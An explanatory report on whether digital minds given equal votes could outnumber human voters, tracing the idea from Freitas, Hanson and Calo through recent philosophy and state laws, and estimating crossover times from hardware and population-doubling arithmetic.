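# Could enfranchised digital minds outvote humans? Population growth, political control and proposed safeguards

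## What the worry is and where it came from

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has, or is widely believed to have, interests that matter for its own sake. It could be an artificial intelligence (AI) that engineers designed from scratch, or a whole-brain emulation, also called an upload, which is a software copy of the structure of a particular human brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, thought it not obvious whether the AI systems of the day, or those soon to follow, were conscious to any degree.

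Economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) gave an early, plain account of how emulation might work. Scientists would model small units of the brain, such as single cells or synapses, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. They would then take a brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the unit models were good enough, the computer would respond to input as the original brain would. The scientists would not need to understand how the brain thinks, much as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works.

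Digital minds can be copied. A technician who can read out the state of a digital mind can write the same state into a second computer while the first keeps running. This creates a copy, a new running instance that is identical to the original at first but diverges as the two have different experiences. A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so Hanson expected the number of emulations to grow as fast as factories could make the hardware and someone could pay for it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, made the same point about digital minds of any origin.

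The franchise is the legal right to vote, and to enfranchise someone is to grant it. Democracies give each adult citizen one vote. They have not needed to consider how many voters one person might produce, because a human takes nine months to bear and, in most countries, another eighteen years to reach voting age. Swamping is the loss of human electoral control that occurs when enfranchised digital minds become numerous enough to decide outcomes. In this report, H is the number of human voters, D is the number of digital voters, and r is the ratio D/H. The crossover time is the time until r = 1, when the two electorates are the same size.

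### The argument

The worry rests on three premises.

1. Digital minds have the vote on the same terms as humans, one each and of equal weight.
2. Digital voters can come into existence far faster than human ones, so r passes 1 and goes on rising.
3. Votes confer control: whoever commands a majority controls the law, and through the law taxation and property.
4. Therefore humans lose control of law and resources.

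There is a gap between the second premise and the third, because a majority of voters may not all vote the same way. Let cohesion be the net share of digital voters on one side of a question, from 0 when they split evenly to 1 when they are unanimous. Suppose every human voter opposes a measure. Digital voters carry it only if cohesion times D exceeds H, or equivalently if r exceeds one divided by cohesion. A unanimous digital electorate wins as soon as r passes 1. If it splits 60 to 40, its cohesion is 0.2 and it must outnumber humans by more than five to one. Under premise 2, that higher threshold would do little more than delay the point at which humans are outvoted. Humans would stay in charge at any ratio only if digital voters split evenly on every question humans care about, and copies of one mind are unlikely to split evenly on many questions.

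Eric James Stone's *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences* describes a scenario in which American law gives AIs the rights of natural-born citizens. An AI can vote at eighteen and run for president at thirty-five, and the courts strike down any limit on its reproduction. An ambitious seventeen-year-old AI makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, the copies have been somewhat changed by experience but are still alike in character. They are old enough to vote, and they elect the original even if every eligible human votes against it. Stone admitted that the case was extreme and that other AIs might multiply in order to vote the other way. Those AIs might defeat the candidate, but humans would still be outnumbered.

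Nobody in Stone's story breaks the law, which separates swamping from the threats that software already poses to elections. Automated accounts can sway human voters, and a fraudster can use a program to cast ballots in the names of people who never voted. In both cases the rightful electorate is still human, and the remedy is to protect it by removing the accounts, checking identities and striking out the false ballots. Swamping needs no deceit, because each digital voter is a registered citizen who casts the one vote they are entitled to, so even perfect identity checks would not change the result.

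It is less clear whether making copies in order to win an election counts as fraud. Members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, debated this in March 1999. In *Re: POL: Extropianism and Politics*, Glen Finney (1999) agreed that dividing into copies solely to vote amounts to voter fraud, but thought it would be hard to find out whether that had been the purpose. He proposed a residency rule under which anyone who multiplied after the deadline would keep a single vote and would have to decide before copying which of the resulting minds would cast it. But the practice is fraud only if the law forbids it. Where the law gives every copy a vote whatever the creator's motive, making copies to win an election is as lawful as raising children to share one's politics.

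### How the idea developed

Both parts of the argument, that machines might vote and that they might reproduce themselves, were in print by 1985. The lawyer Robert Freitas (1985) ended *The Legal Rights of Robots*, a light-hearted magazine article, by suggesting that machines might one day have enough votes to turn politicians out, and wondering where the "robot bloc" would stand. A little earlier in the article, Freitas had cited a NASA study which estimated that self-reproducing robots could be developed in twenty years for less than $10 billion, but he did not connect this to voting. Hanson came closer to linking them nine years later, but was mainly interested in how copying would affect wages. He gave voting one sentence, suggesting that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification and that large families of copies would easily find candidates to represent them. His section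 on politics deals instead with bans on uploading, taxes on uploads and the danger of revolt. In the law review article *Personhood and Intelligent Artifacts*, Hubbard (2011) asked directly whether each artificial person should have one vote even if manufacturers could mass-produce such persons. Hubbard thought that limits on duplicates might be necessary and very hard to draft or enforce, but left the question as beyond the article's scope.

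In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked readers of the online forum LessWrong which virtues of democracy could survive in a world of emulations, and which should. His post, *Ideas wanted* (Armstrong, 2013), listed nine virtues that people claim for democracy, including legitimacy, stability, one vote for each person and a check on any group that would hold power indefinitely.

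Several replies tried to preserve the equal vote by changing who holds it and when. One participant proposed letting copies vote only after they had had time to diverge from the original. Others objected that designers could make emulations that do not diverge, and that selection would favour them, though a delay would at least stop people from copying themselves just before an election and merging again afterwards. Another proposal was that anyone who made a copy would divide their voting power with it, so that the balance of opinion would shift only when somebody changed their mind. A further suggestion was to replace elections with a composite representative to which each citizen would contribute memories. A thousand copies would hold nearly the same memories as one, so they would gain almost no extra influence.

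The idea of restricting copying itself drew harsher criticism. One participant argued that if every copy has a vote, the state must license copying, but anyone rich enough to run copies will still want them. The result would be either a huge class of unlicensed copies without votes or an underground that the government represses brutally. Others in the thread thought unrestricted copying was so dangerous that they would have accepted a ban anyway. The contributors, mostly pseudonymous, were sharing quick thoughts, and none worked out a proposal in detail. The thread is still useful as an early inventory of ideas, because vote-sharing and waiting periods both reappeared in later academic work.

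Two years later, the law professor Ryan Calo (2015) named the problem the "Copy or Vote Paradox" in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. Calo began with a thought experiment by the legal scholar James Boyle, in which an AI announces that it is self-aware and no one can discredit the claim. In Calo's version, the AI has also read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 decision in which the US Supreme Court counted procreation among the basic civil rights. It claims the right to copy itself because it knows no other way to reproduce. The copies then want to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually they demand a path to the vote. Calo argued that granting all this to beings that can copy themselves without limit would overwhelm the system of government, so either the right to copy or the right to vote must be denied. The article does not say which.

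This dilemma is overstated. An equal vote is incompatible with an unlimited right to copy, but not with limited versions of either, such as a yearly quota of copies or a vote that copies share. The appeal to *Skinner* is also weaker than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who can pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and take out a baby every few minutes, and they think such a society would likely restrict how often people reproduced. If they are right, people's current reproductive freedom depends a good deal on pregnancy being slow, and a court would not have to extend that freedom unchanged to a being that can duplicate itself at will.

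The paradox takes up about a paragraph of a long article on robotics. Calo used it to show how much scholars leave out when they pick one manageable question about conscious machines, and wrote that little in the literature gave confidence that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future. That forecast now looks wrong, but the paradox doesn't depend on it. The Washington Times (2015) reprinted Calo's closing question the year the article appeared. In The Boston Globe (2017), Calo asked whether an AI able to make ten million versions of itself every second, a number chosen for effect, should get a vote for each. At that rate the copies would outnumber all living humans in under fifteen minutes. Calo's more lasting remark in the same interview was that the US Constitution rests on a set of physical and biological understandings, with rules that suit people who are born,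 grow old and die.

Shulman and Bostrom cite Calo on the puzzle and argue that if prolific digital minds made up an enormous supermajority of the population, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control of transfer payments and the system of property rights. Much of their paper concerns minds that can draw far more well-being from a given resource than humans can, but they argue that the political problem is not only one for utilitarians. Most people already accept political equality, reproductive liberty and even-handed welfare payments, and these principles may be enough to set human interests against those of a fast-growing digital population.

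Bostrom and Shulman's later *Propositions* shifted the focus from machines that want offspring to anyone who manufactures voters. They wrote that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. In *Strange Intelligence*, a draft that cites work from 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy AI person making a million duplicates of itself just in time to register for the November elections.

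### Which premises can be denied

The most direct way to deny premise 1 is to refuse digital minds the vote. Anyone who does this needs a reason that applies even to an emulation with the memories and character of a former human voter. Schwitzgebel observes that a duplicate without a vote is not fully the equal of the original. A milder denial gives digital minds the vote but changes how votes are counted. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of duplicates might have to share voting power with them, and defend this by saying that humans would accept the same rule if they could duplicate themselves. *3. Uploading*, an essay on LessWrong, ties the vote to the original biological individual, whose copies then divide it among themselves. Such rules work well enough for copies of people, but it isn't obvious how they would apply to a mind that was never human, or to a manufacturer who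 alters each new mind slightly and calls it an original. Waiting periods, such as the eighteen years that copies wait in Stone's story, are weaker still. Schwitzgebel considers a wait of seven years, which is typical for immigrants seeking citizenship, and still expects political chaos after a few election cycles.

Premise 2 is partly a matter of fact. It fails if digital minds are never built, or remain scarce or expensive. The state could also make it false by limiting how many minds anyone may create. The limit would have to be tight, since even one copy per mind per year would double the population annually. It would also have to cover every machine that could run a mind, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that governing such hardware means monitoring privately owned computers.

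Someone who accepts the first two premises can still dispute premise 3, because constitutions often prevent a simple majority from changing some things. Entrenchment makes a legal rule harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority, which is a stated share of votes above one half. A group veto requires the separate consent of a named group, whatever its size, and reserved seats are places in a legislature that only members of such a group may fill or elect. Humans and digital minds might also live in separate polities, each with its own electorate. Where these arrangements protect humans as humans, they make political power depend on what sort of being a voter is, and restricting the franchise by kind has a bad history.

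Another reply is to let the digital majority keep its full voting power and rely on how it will vote. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to uphold protections for humans. The conclusion that humans would lose control would still hold, and they would depend on the goodwill of their successors. Some people may not find this alarming, since every human generation comes to depend on its children in the same way. The parallel is imperfect because parents hand over power slowly to people they have raised, whereas the humans in Stone's story lose an election to 250 million copies of one candidate.

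## Whether digital minds would be given the vote

No government has given a digital mind the vote, so premise 1 is a prediction. It would come true if the reasons for including digital minds proved hard to reject and a legislature or court acted on them. Those reasons are stronger than one would expect from current law, at least for an emulation of a former human voter.

### Tests for membership of an electorate

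Before a group can decide anything by vote, someone has to settle who belongs to it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and they have two main answers. The all-affected principle gives the right to take part in a decision to everyone whose interests it affects, while the all-subjected principle gives that right to everyone the decision binds. In practice, states also require voters to be able to form a political judgement and act on it, and they usually test this crudely, by setting a minimum age.

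Who gets a vote under the all-affected principle depends on which interests count. On the broadest view, anything organised towards a goal has an interest in reaching it. Existing AI systems would then qualify for the vote, but so would trees and viruses. Theorists can avoid this by counting only the interests of beings with minds, though they disagree about how sophisticated those minds must be. If consciousness is enough, any digital mind that can suffer qualifies, along with infants and many animals. If the relevant interest is in leading an autonomous life, a voter must be able to form, revise and pursue its own plans. That would exclude small children but include an AI with this ability, even if it feels nothing. An emulation that thinks as its original did would meet the autonomy requirement, and it would also meet the consciousness requirement if emulations are conscious.

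Akova (2023), in *Artificially sentient beings*, lists ways in which human decisions would affect digital minds. Governments would influence how much energy they receive, whether they can get materials for repairs and what legal status they have. Akova makes an exception for digital minds in self-sufficient virtual worlds, arguing that if what happens inside such a world has no effect outside it, and vice versa, each population should vote only on its own affairs. This exception is probably narrow, because every virtual world runs on physical machines that use electricity and are located in some jurisdiction. Akova's own example of a conflict between the two populations is how to divide the energy supply.

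Akova finds the all-subjected principle simpler to apply. Humans would expect a robot living among them to obey the law and would hold it liable if it did not, so the robot should have a say in changing the law. Human law would probably govern virtual worlds too, so the principle would make no exception for their residents.

Theorists disagree, however, about what it takes for a law to bind someone. One view is that law binds every legal person, meaning any entity that can hold legal rights and duties. Legislatures can choose which entities have this status, and have given it to companies and even rivers. On this view, a legislature could keep digital minds out of the electorate by refusing to call them persons while still regulating everything they do, so the principle would not constrain it. A stricter view is that law binds only those who can understand and follow it. The strictest view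 adds that they must be able to recognise the law as legitimate, rather than as an obstacle to avoid. A faithful emulation would have as much of this moral capacity as the original human, but it is uncertain whether an AI designed from scratch would have it.

Neither being subject to the law nor having interests is enough by itself to justify a vote. A company must obey the law and is able to, yet it has no vote, plausibly because it has no interests apart from those of the people involved in it. An infant has interests but cannot use a ballot. The most plausible test therefore requires both interests of one's own and the ability to reason and act politically. Under this test, a machine that suffers but cannot think about politics would have a claim to protection, as an infant has, but not to a vote. It is harder to decide whether a machine that reasons well about justice but feels nothing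 should have a vote.

All these tests apply to one candidate at a time. They don't depend on how a candidate came into existence or how many others like it exist, so if a mind qualifies, so does every exact copy of it, even if there are a million. This did no harm while every candidate was human, but anyone who applies the same tests to digital minds will arrive at the version of premise 1 that leads to swamping, unless they add a condition that human electorates have never needed.

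### The case for including them

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) base their argument on a fictional emulation named Emma. A company called OpenMind builds her from brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then aligns her, which means shaping her goals until they match human values. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that the company is liable to commit, including deceiving her, confining her and destroying copies of her. The tenth is disenfranchisement. Emma has roughly the mental makeup of an adult human, so she has a similar interest in taking part in the systems that shape her life. She must live under the rules of those systems, but she cannot vote, own property or make contracts. She may not even develop political opinions, because OpenMind wants an apolitical product that won't annoy customers.

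They consider whether the company could fix this by appointing an officer to defend Emma's interests. They think such an officer may well be necessary but is far from enough, since Emma lives under laws and institutions that OpenMind does not control. The company also could not ensure that her copies work only in places that represent them adequately.

Bradley and Saad add that Emma's treatment would need justifying even if there were only a 1% probability that she had interests comparable to a human's. This argument is persuasive about suffering, where the company loses time and money by being cautious, but less persuasive about voting. Giving the vote to a system with no interests takes influence away from voters who have them, so giving it as a precaution can itself wrong people.

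The story raises a further difficulty because OpenMind deletes Emma's belief that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems during her training. If her copies were then given the vote, they would vote according to values the company had chosen for them. Enfranchisement would give Emma a real say only if someone first stopped OpenMind from shaping her politics, but Bradley and Saad think such shaping is integral to alignment. They conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until these problems are solved. Not creating Emma would avoid the wrong of disenfranchising her, and it is as good a way of respecting their argument as giving her the vote.

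Another argument for inclusion does not require digital minds to be sentient. The American philosopher John Rawls held that people are equal citizens because they have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes a life worth living. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI could have both powers without being sentient, and that it would then be a person with a claim to full political enfranchisement. They do not think present systems qualify, and they expect that engineers would have to build in both powers deliberately.

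Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue against adding sentience as a requirement for citizenship. In one thought experiment, an AI with both moral powers but no feelings gets an upgrade that gives it the faint sentience of a shrimp. If citizenship required sentience, the upgrade would raise the AI from the moral standing of a chair to that of a full citizen, even though it had become no better at cooperating. They argue that demanding more sentience moves the threshold without explaining why it matters, and that grading citizens by how much they feel would produce a caste system. They also think that a liberal state should not examine the inner lives of would-be citizens, and that humans would find such a test insulting.

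Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that behaviour alone can be reasonable grounds for attributing the two powers. They want the powers to be robust and to persist over time, so a chatbot that talks well about justice in one short conversation would not qualify. Critics who accept most of this could still worry that a company that wanted voters would have a strong incentive to train systems to pass a behavioural test.

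Howells-Whitaker and Lazar nevertheless reject simply extending citizens' existing rights to artificial persons unchanged. Rawls was describing justice among beings who are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to attack and dependent on one another for scarce resources. An artificial person might split into many copies, merge them again, restore itself from a backup and live indefinitely, and it might have little need to cooperate with humans. "One person, one vote" also assumes that officials can count persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no clear way to count the persons in a system that duplicates and recombines itself, and they leave open how many votes it should have in a fair election.

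This weakens premise 1 without refuting it. Giving one full vote to every running copy goes further than recognising a digital mind as a person with a claim to political standing. But that step is hard to avoid for anyone who also says that artificial persons are free and equal. Copies that have lived apart for twenty years are separate people by most ordinary standards, and it is difficult to call one of them the equal of her human neighbour while giving her a thousandth of his vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar insist that beings with the two moral powers are persons, and that awkward consequences cannot cancel their standing. Those consequences therefore need to be considered before such beings are created.

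### The case for keeping them out

In a short blog post from May 2026, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson gives two reasons for denying artefacts legal personhood. The first is that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so giving any artefact legal personhood would break justice and democracy. The second is that anything "manufacturable and quickly replicable", if given responsibility, would become a means for capital to exercise power. She adds that the large AI models that are harder to replicate are corporate infrastructure, and that corporations are not people either.

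The claim about peers is the weaker of the two. Bryson asserts it in the post and refers readers to longer papers for the details. It is most plausible for software that a company designed as a product, and much less so for an emulation of a former voter who asks to stay on the electoral register. A company manufactured her, but democracies don't ordinarily make the vote depend on how a citizen was conceived.

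The claim about replication is stronger because it would hold even if digital minds were conscious, wise and fully deserving of respect. It is close to Bostrom and Shulman's worry about mass-produced voters. Each digital mind might have a good individual claim to the vote, but creating many of them could still be a way to buy political power. Neither the story of Emma nor the argument from Rawls removes this problem.

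The best reply is that the danger lies in makers' control over voters, and that democracies have faced a version of it before. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications because he thought people without property would vote as others told them to. Reformers later introduced the secret ballot, which protected dependent voters without taking away their votes. By analogy, a state should restrict what manufacturers may do and let digital minds vote. If an emulation pays for her own hardware and has agreed never to copy herself, no one else controls her vote, and Bryson's point about replication gives no reason to exclude her.

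The analogy is limited because a secret ballot prevents a landlord from checking how a tenant voted, but it can't prevent a manufacturer from setting a digital voter's opinions before creating it. Bryson's argument is therefore a good reason to withhold the vote until there are enforceable limits on copying and on the design of political values, but not to withhold it permanently.

### The law in late 2026

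AI systems have no legal rights or duties of their own in the United States, according to the most recent survey of American law, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, AI Frontiers, September 2026). Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and, since then, Tennessee have passed laws to keep it that way. Legislators in eight other states have introduced similar bills.

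The sponsors of the earliest of these laws mainly wanted to stop courts and voters from giving legal rights to rivers and animals, and they added AI to the list. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces a later bill in Washington State to the same concern. A state representative introduced the bill, which would deny legal status to AI, the weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects, three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. The drafters of bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the same list of eleven excluded categories from Utah.

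Since 2025 the bills have dealt more directly with AI. Proposals in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would legally classify AI systems as non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company. Thaddeus Claggett, an Ohio sponsor, told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a longer report on the bills, attributes them to religious belief, concern for children and fear that companies will blame their software for harm. It reports almost no organised opposition.

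These laws change little for now, since AI could not vote in any of the four states before they passed. Their main effect is on judges, who might otherwise recognise an AI as a person when deciding a case. Because the laws are ordinary statutes, a later legislature can repeal them, and they cannot settle what the federal Constitution means. They also might not cover emulations. A court would have to decide whether "artificial intelligence" includes a software copy of a former citizen of the state.

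*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws that treat embryos as people. Some supporters of such laws appeal to what an embryo may become, and the article suggests that the same reasoning would favour AI, which may come to share human characteristics. The parallel is not very close, because an embryo itself develops into an adult, whereas today's AI model usually stays much the same while its developer trains a successor.

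Opposition extends beyond state legislatures. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, which a wide range of political and civil organisations have endorsed. Its signatories reject legal personhood for AI and oppose designing AI systems that would deserve it. This position is more coherent than a ban on personhood alone, because it implies that a being that deserved standing would have a grievance if refused it.

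### How the vote could come

A legislature could extend the vote to digital minds. In the United States this could happen state by state, because states have wide power to set voter qualifications. Digital minds would need citizenship to vote in federal elections, since federal law bars non-citizens from voting in them. But some American towns already let non-citizen residents vote in local elections, so a small jurisdiction could let digital residents vote long before the country as a whole had decided whether to. Human voters could reverse the decision only while they still had enough votes to do so.

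A court could be the first to act, but recognizing a digital mind as a legal person would not be enough to give it the vote. Legal persons are not necessarily citizens, and not every citizen may vote. Corporations have long been persons for certain legal purposes but cannot vote, and children are citizens who cannot vote. An AI with no human past would need to establish personhood, citizenship and eligibility to vote separately. An emulation of a registered voter could make a simpler argument, that she is the same citizen as before and the state is trying to take away a right she already has. A sympathetic judge might agree. If a second copy then made an identical claim, the court would have to choose between two people with equally good evidence or register both.

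Digital minds might also get the vote after a series of smaller concessions made for practical reasons. Alexander and Caviola, in AI Frontiers, describe a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. An AI with assets has something to lose, so courts could fine it and other parties could sue it. This reasoning is about incentives, so it applies whether or not the AI is conscious. But an AI that owns property will probably pay tax on it and live under the laws that govern it, and the all-subjected principle derives a right to vote from those facts. Married women in Britain similarly gained control of their own property in 1882, and some gained the parliamentary vote in 1918.

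Economic rights would make digital minds more likely to get the vote, but not certain to. Corporations have held property for centuries without a demand for votes following. However, the humans behind a corporation can already vote, and a corporation has no wishes of its own, while digital minds may ask for rights very persuasively. Alexander and Caviola suggest that a state worried about mass-produced voters could ban only AI voting and keep its other options open. They also speculate that taking part in elections might teach AI agents to respect civic duties, but they offer this only as a possibility to study.

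### What the public might accept

The best available forecast of public opinion comes from Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked respondents to imagine the world ten years after the first digital mind is created, assuming that it is a machine-learning system and appears by 2040. Their definition of a digital mind is narrower than this report's, covering only computer systems capable of subjective experience.

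Fifty of the 67 respondents estimated what share of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 32.3%. Answers varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 23.1 percentage points and an interquartile range of 25 points. Only one respondent in ten expected a majority of citizens to be in favour. Support for giving digital minds the vote would probably be lower still, because the question's example of a civil right was self-ownership.

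The other answers suggest that disbelief in digital minds would not be the main obstacle. The median forecasts were that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist and 50% would want to protect them from harm. On this view, many people would accept that digital minds can suffer but still refuse them civil rights. Respondents thought economic interest and the wish to keep power would both contribute.

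These are guesses about future public opinion, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important. However, existing polls give fairly close results. Akova cites a 2021 survey in which about 37% of respondents agreed that sentient robots and AIs should have legal rights, while about 58% wanted a global ban on developing sentience in them.

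Digital minds may demand the vote themselves. Caviola and Saad also asked how likely it was that, ten years on, at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently and proactively claim civil rights such as self-ownership, legal personhood or the vote. The median answer was 70%. That threshold is low for a population that could be very large. Respondents also pointed out that developers have strong incentives to train their systems not to make such claims. If developers succeed, voters will hear few demands for the vote, but they will be able to infer very little from this about what digital minds would want if they were free to say.

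## How fast digital voters could outnumber human voters

If a legislature or court overcame this reluctance and gave digital minds equal votes, how long humans kept their majority would depend on how many digital voters there were at first, how quickly they multiplied and how much hardware existed to run them.

### Crossover under steady doubling

Let D₀ be the number of digital voters on the day they get the vote, and T the time in which their number doubles. After a time t there are D₀ × 2^(t/T) of them. Setting this equal to H, the number of human voters, and solving for t gives the crossover time:

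t = T × log₂(H/D₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. The formula treats H as fixed, which is a fair approximation because the human electorate of a rich country grows by about 1% a year or less.

About 245 million people were eligible to vote in the 2024 US general election. The University of Florida Election Lab's *2024 General Election Turnout* describes calculating such figures by taking all residents aged 18 or over, subtracting non-citizens and people who have lost the vote through a felony conviction, and adding eligible citizens overseas. If 10,000 digital voters join this electorate, H/D₀ is 24,500 and crossover takes about 14.6 doublings, compared with about 7.9 if a million join.

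| Doubling time | Crossover from 10,000 digital voters | Crossover from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 29.2 years | 15.9 years |
| One year | 14.6 years | 7.9 years |
| Six months | 7.3 years | 4.0 years |

Schwitzgebel considers a rule under which each AI person may copy itself only once a year, so that nobody can produce a burst of duplicates just before an election. Even with this limit, the population would double every year if everyone used the allowance and nobody died, growing about a thousandfold in a decade. Ten thousand voters would become 10 million in that time and outnumber the human electorate within another five years.

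If copies must wait seven years to vote but may copy themselves in the meantime, crossover comes only seven years later, after 21.6 years. The digital electorate in any year then consists of all the digital minds that existed seven years earlier, so it still doubles annually. Forbidding copies from copying themselves until they can vote would be far more effective. It would stretch the doubling time to about three years and put crossover nearly half a century away. Schwitzgebel considers a similar measure, imposing humanlike costs and delays on AI reproduction, but adds that AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive.

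### Deciding elections before crossover

Human voters disagree, so a digital minority can decide an election long before it becomes a majority. Suppose humans cast V votes and one side leads by a share m of them. If all D digital voters vote, with cohesion c, they add a net c × D votes to the other side. They reverse the result once c × D exceeds m × V, or equivalently once D exceeds V × m/c. If both groups turn out at the same rate, the formula also works with eligible voters, and digital voters become pivotal once D exceeds H × m/c. When humans are unanimous, m is 1 and the threshold is r greater than 1/c, as given at the start of this report.

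In 2024 Americans cast about 155 million votes for president, and Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris by about 2.3 million, or 1.5%. Turnout was a little under two-thirds of eligible voters, with an early national estimate of 64.5% (Bay News 9, 2024). If digital voters had turned out at the same rate as humans and all voted for Harris, 3.6 million of them would have reversed the popular vote. If every digital voter had cast a ballot, 2.3 million would have been enough. If they had instead split 60 to 40 for Harris, it would have taken about 18 million at the human turnout rate, or 11 million at full turnout.

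A population of 10,000 digital voters would reach 3.6 million after about 8.5 doublings. At one doubling a year, a unanimous digital electorate could therefore decide an election this close about six years before crossover. The Electoral College lowers the threshold further. Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by a combined 230,000 votes or so, and Harris would have become president if she had won all three. Fewer than five doublings would produce that many digital voters, although they would need to live in the right states and all vote the same way.

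Deciding close elections is a much weaker power than ruling. A bloc with 2% of the vote can choose between two human parties, but it cannot pass a law that most humans oppose unless one of those parties agrees. Pensioners and religious minorities already have this kind of influence. Unlike these groups, digital voters would need fewer human allies at each successive election. The party they favoured would also have a growing interest in blocking any limit on copying, at a time when human voters could still impose one.

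### How many minds the hardware could run

The number of digital voters can keep doubling only while there is enough hardware to run them. The maximum number that can run at full speed at any time is the available computing power divided by the amount each mind needs.

Analysts usually measure AI hardware in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. The research group Epoch AI counted over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, the January stock would reach about 45 million by December 2026. July figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) imply a total of about 44 million, somewhat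 ahead of the trend. An estimate of 45 million is accurate enough here because the other half of the calculation is uncertain by factors of thousands. The United States has received about 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which puts American capacity at roughly 3.2 × 10²² operations a second.

Nobody knows how much computing power a humanlike mind needs. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. His estimates from the brain's known mechanisms mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. An emulation could need more computing power, because it has to reproduce how a brain works as well as what it can do. In their 2008 roadmap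 for whole-brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that it would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second to model neurons as simple spiking units and about 10²² to model their electrical behaviour in detail.

The table below converts these estimates into populations, assuming that all American AI hardware runs digital minds. The last two columns give the time until that hardware could run 245 million of them, one at Emberson's growth rate and the other at 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown at that slower rate since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to match it.

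| Operations per second for one mind | Minds US hardware could run, end of 2026 | Years to 245 million at 3.3× a year | Years at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | already possible | already possible |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10¹⁷ | 320,000 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 10¹⁸ | 32,000 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 10²² | 3 | 15.2 | 19.8 |

These figures are hardware capacities, and no known software would turn the hardware into humanlike minds. But the table does show that a high computing requirement per mind would delay crossover only modestly. Estimates of that requirement differ by a factor of a billion, yet the dates differ by less than twenty years, because each tenfold increase delays crossover by only 1.9 years at the faster growth rate and 2.5 years at the slower one. Giving digital minds only a tenth of the hardware would likewise delay crossover by about two years, and a hundredth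 by four or five.

The cost of running digital minds matters much more in the first few years. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AGI), points out that the world would be virtually unchanged just after AGI arrives if each system is expensive to run, whereas hundreds of millions might run at once if they are cheap. Humans could then lose their majority in the first election after digital minds got the vote, with no chance to reconsider while the digital population grew.

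A second estimate is based on existing AI agents rather than comparisons with the brain. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, given the supply of the fast memory the chips require, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run. They counted one continuously running session of a model as one agent. Agents running the most capable models would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since a continuous session works about 4.2 times as many hours as an employee with a 40-hour week, this equals 33 million to 167 million sessions. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion sessions.

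No one knows whether any of these sessions has interests of its own. But if digital minds need about as much computing power as current agents, the estimate implies that chips worldwide could support a digital population comparable in size to the American electorate by the end of 2027.

The population could also grow faster than the stock of chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Software is also improving. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. They calculate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If the computation needed to run a mind also fell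 threefold a year, 3.3-fold annual growth in hardware would allow the population to grow tenfold a year, doubling in less than four months. Emulations would probably gain less from better software, because an emulation that is simplified too far may no longer be a copy of the person.

### What the 2025 survey predicted

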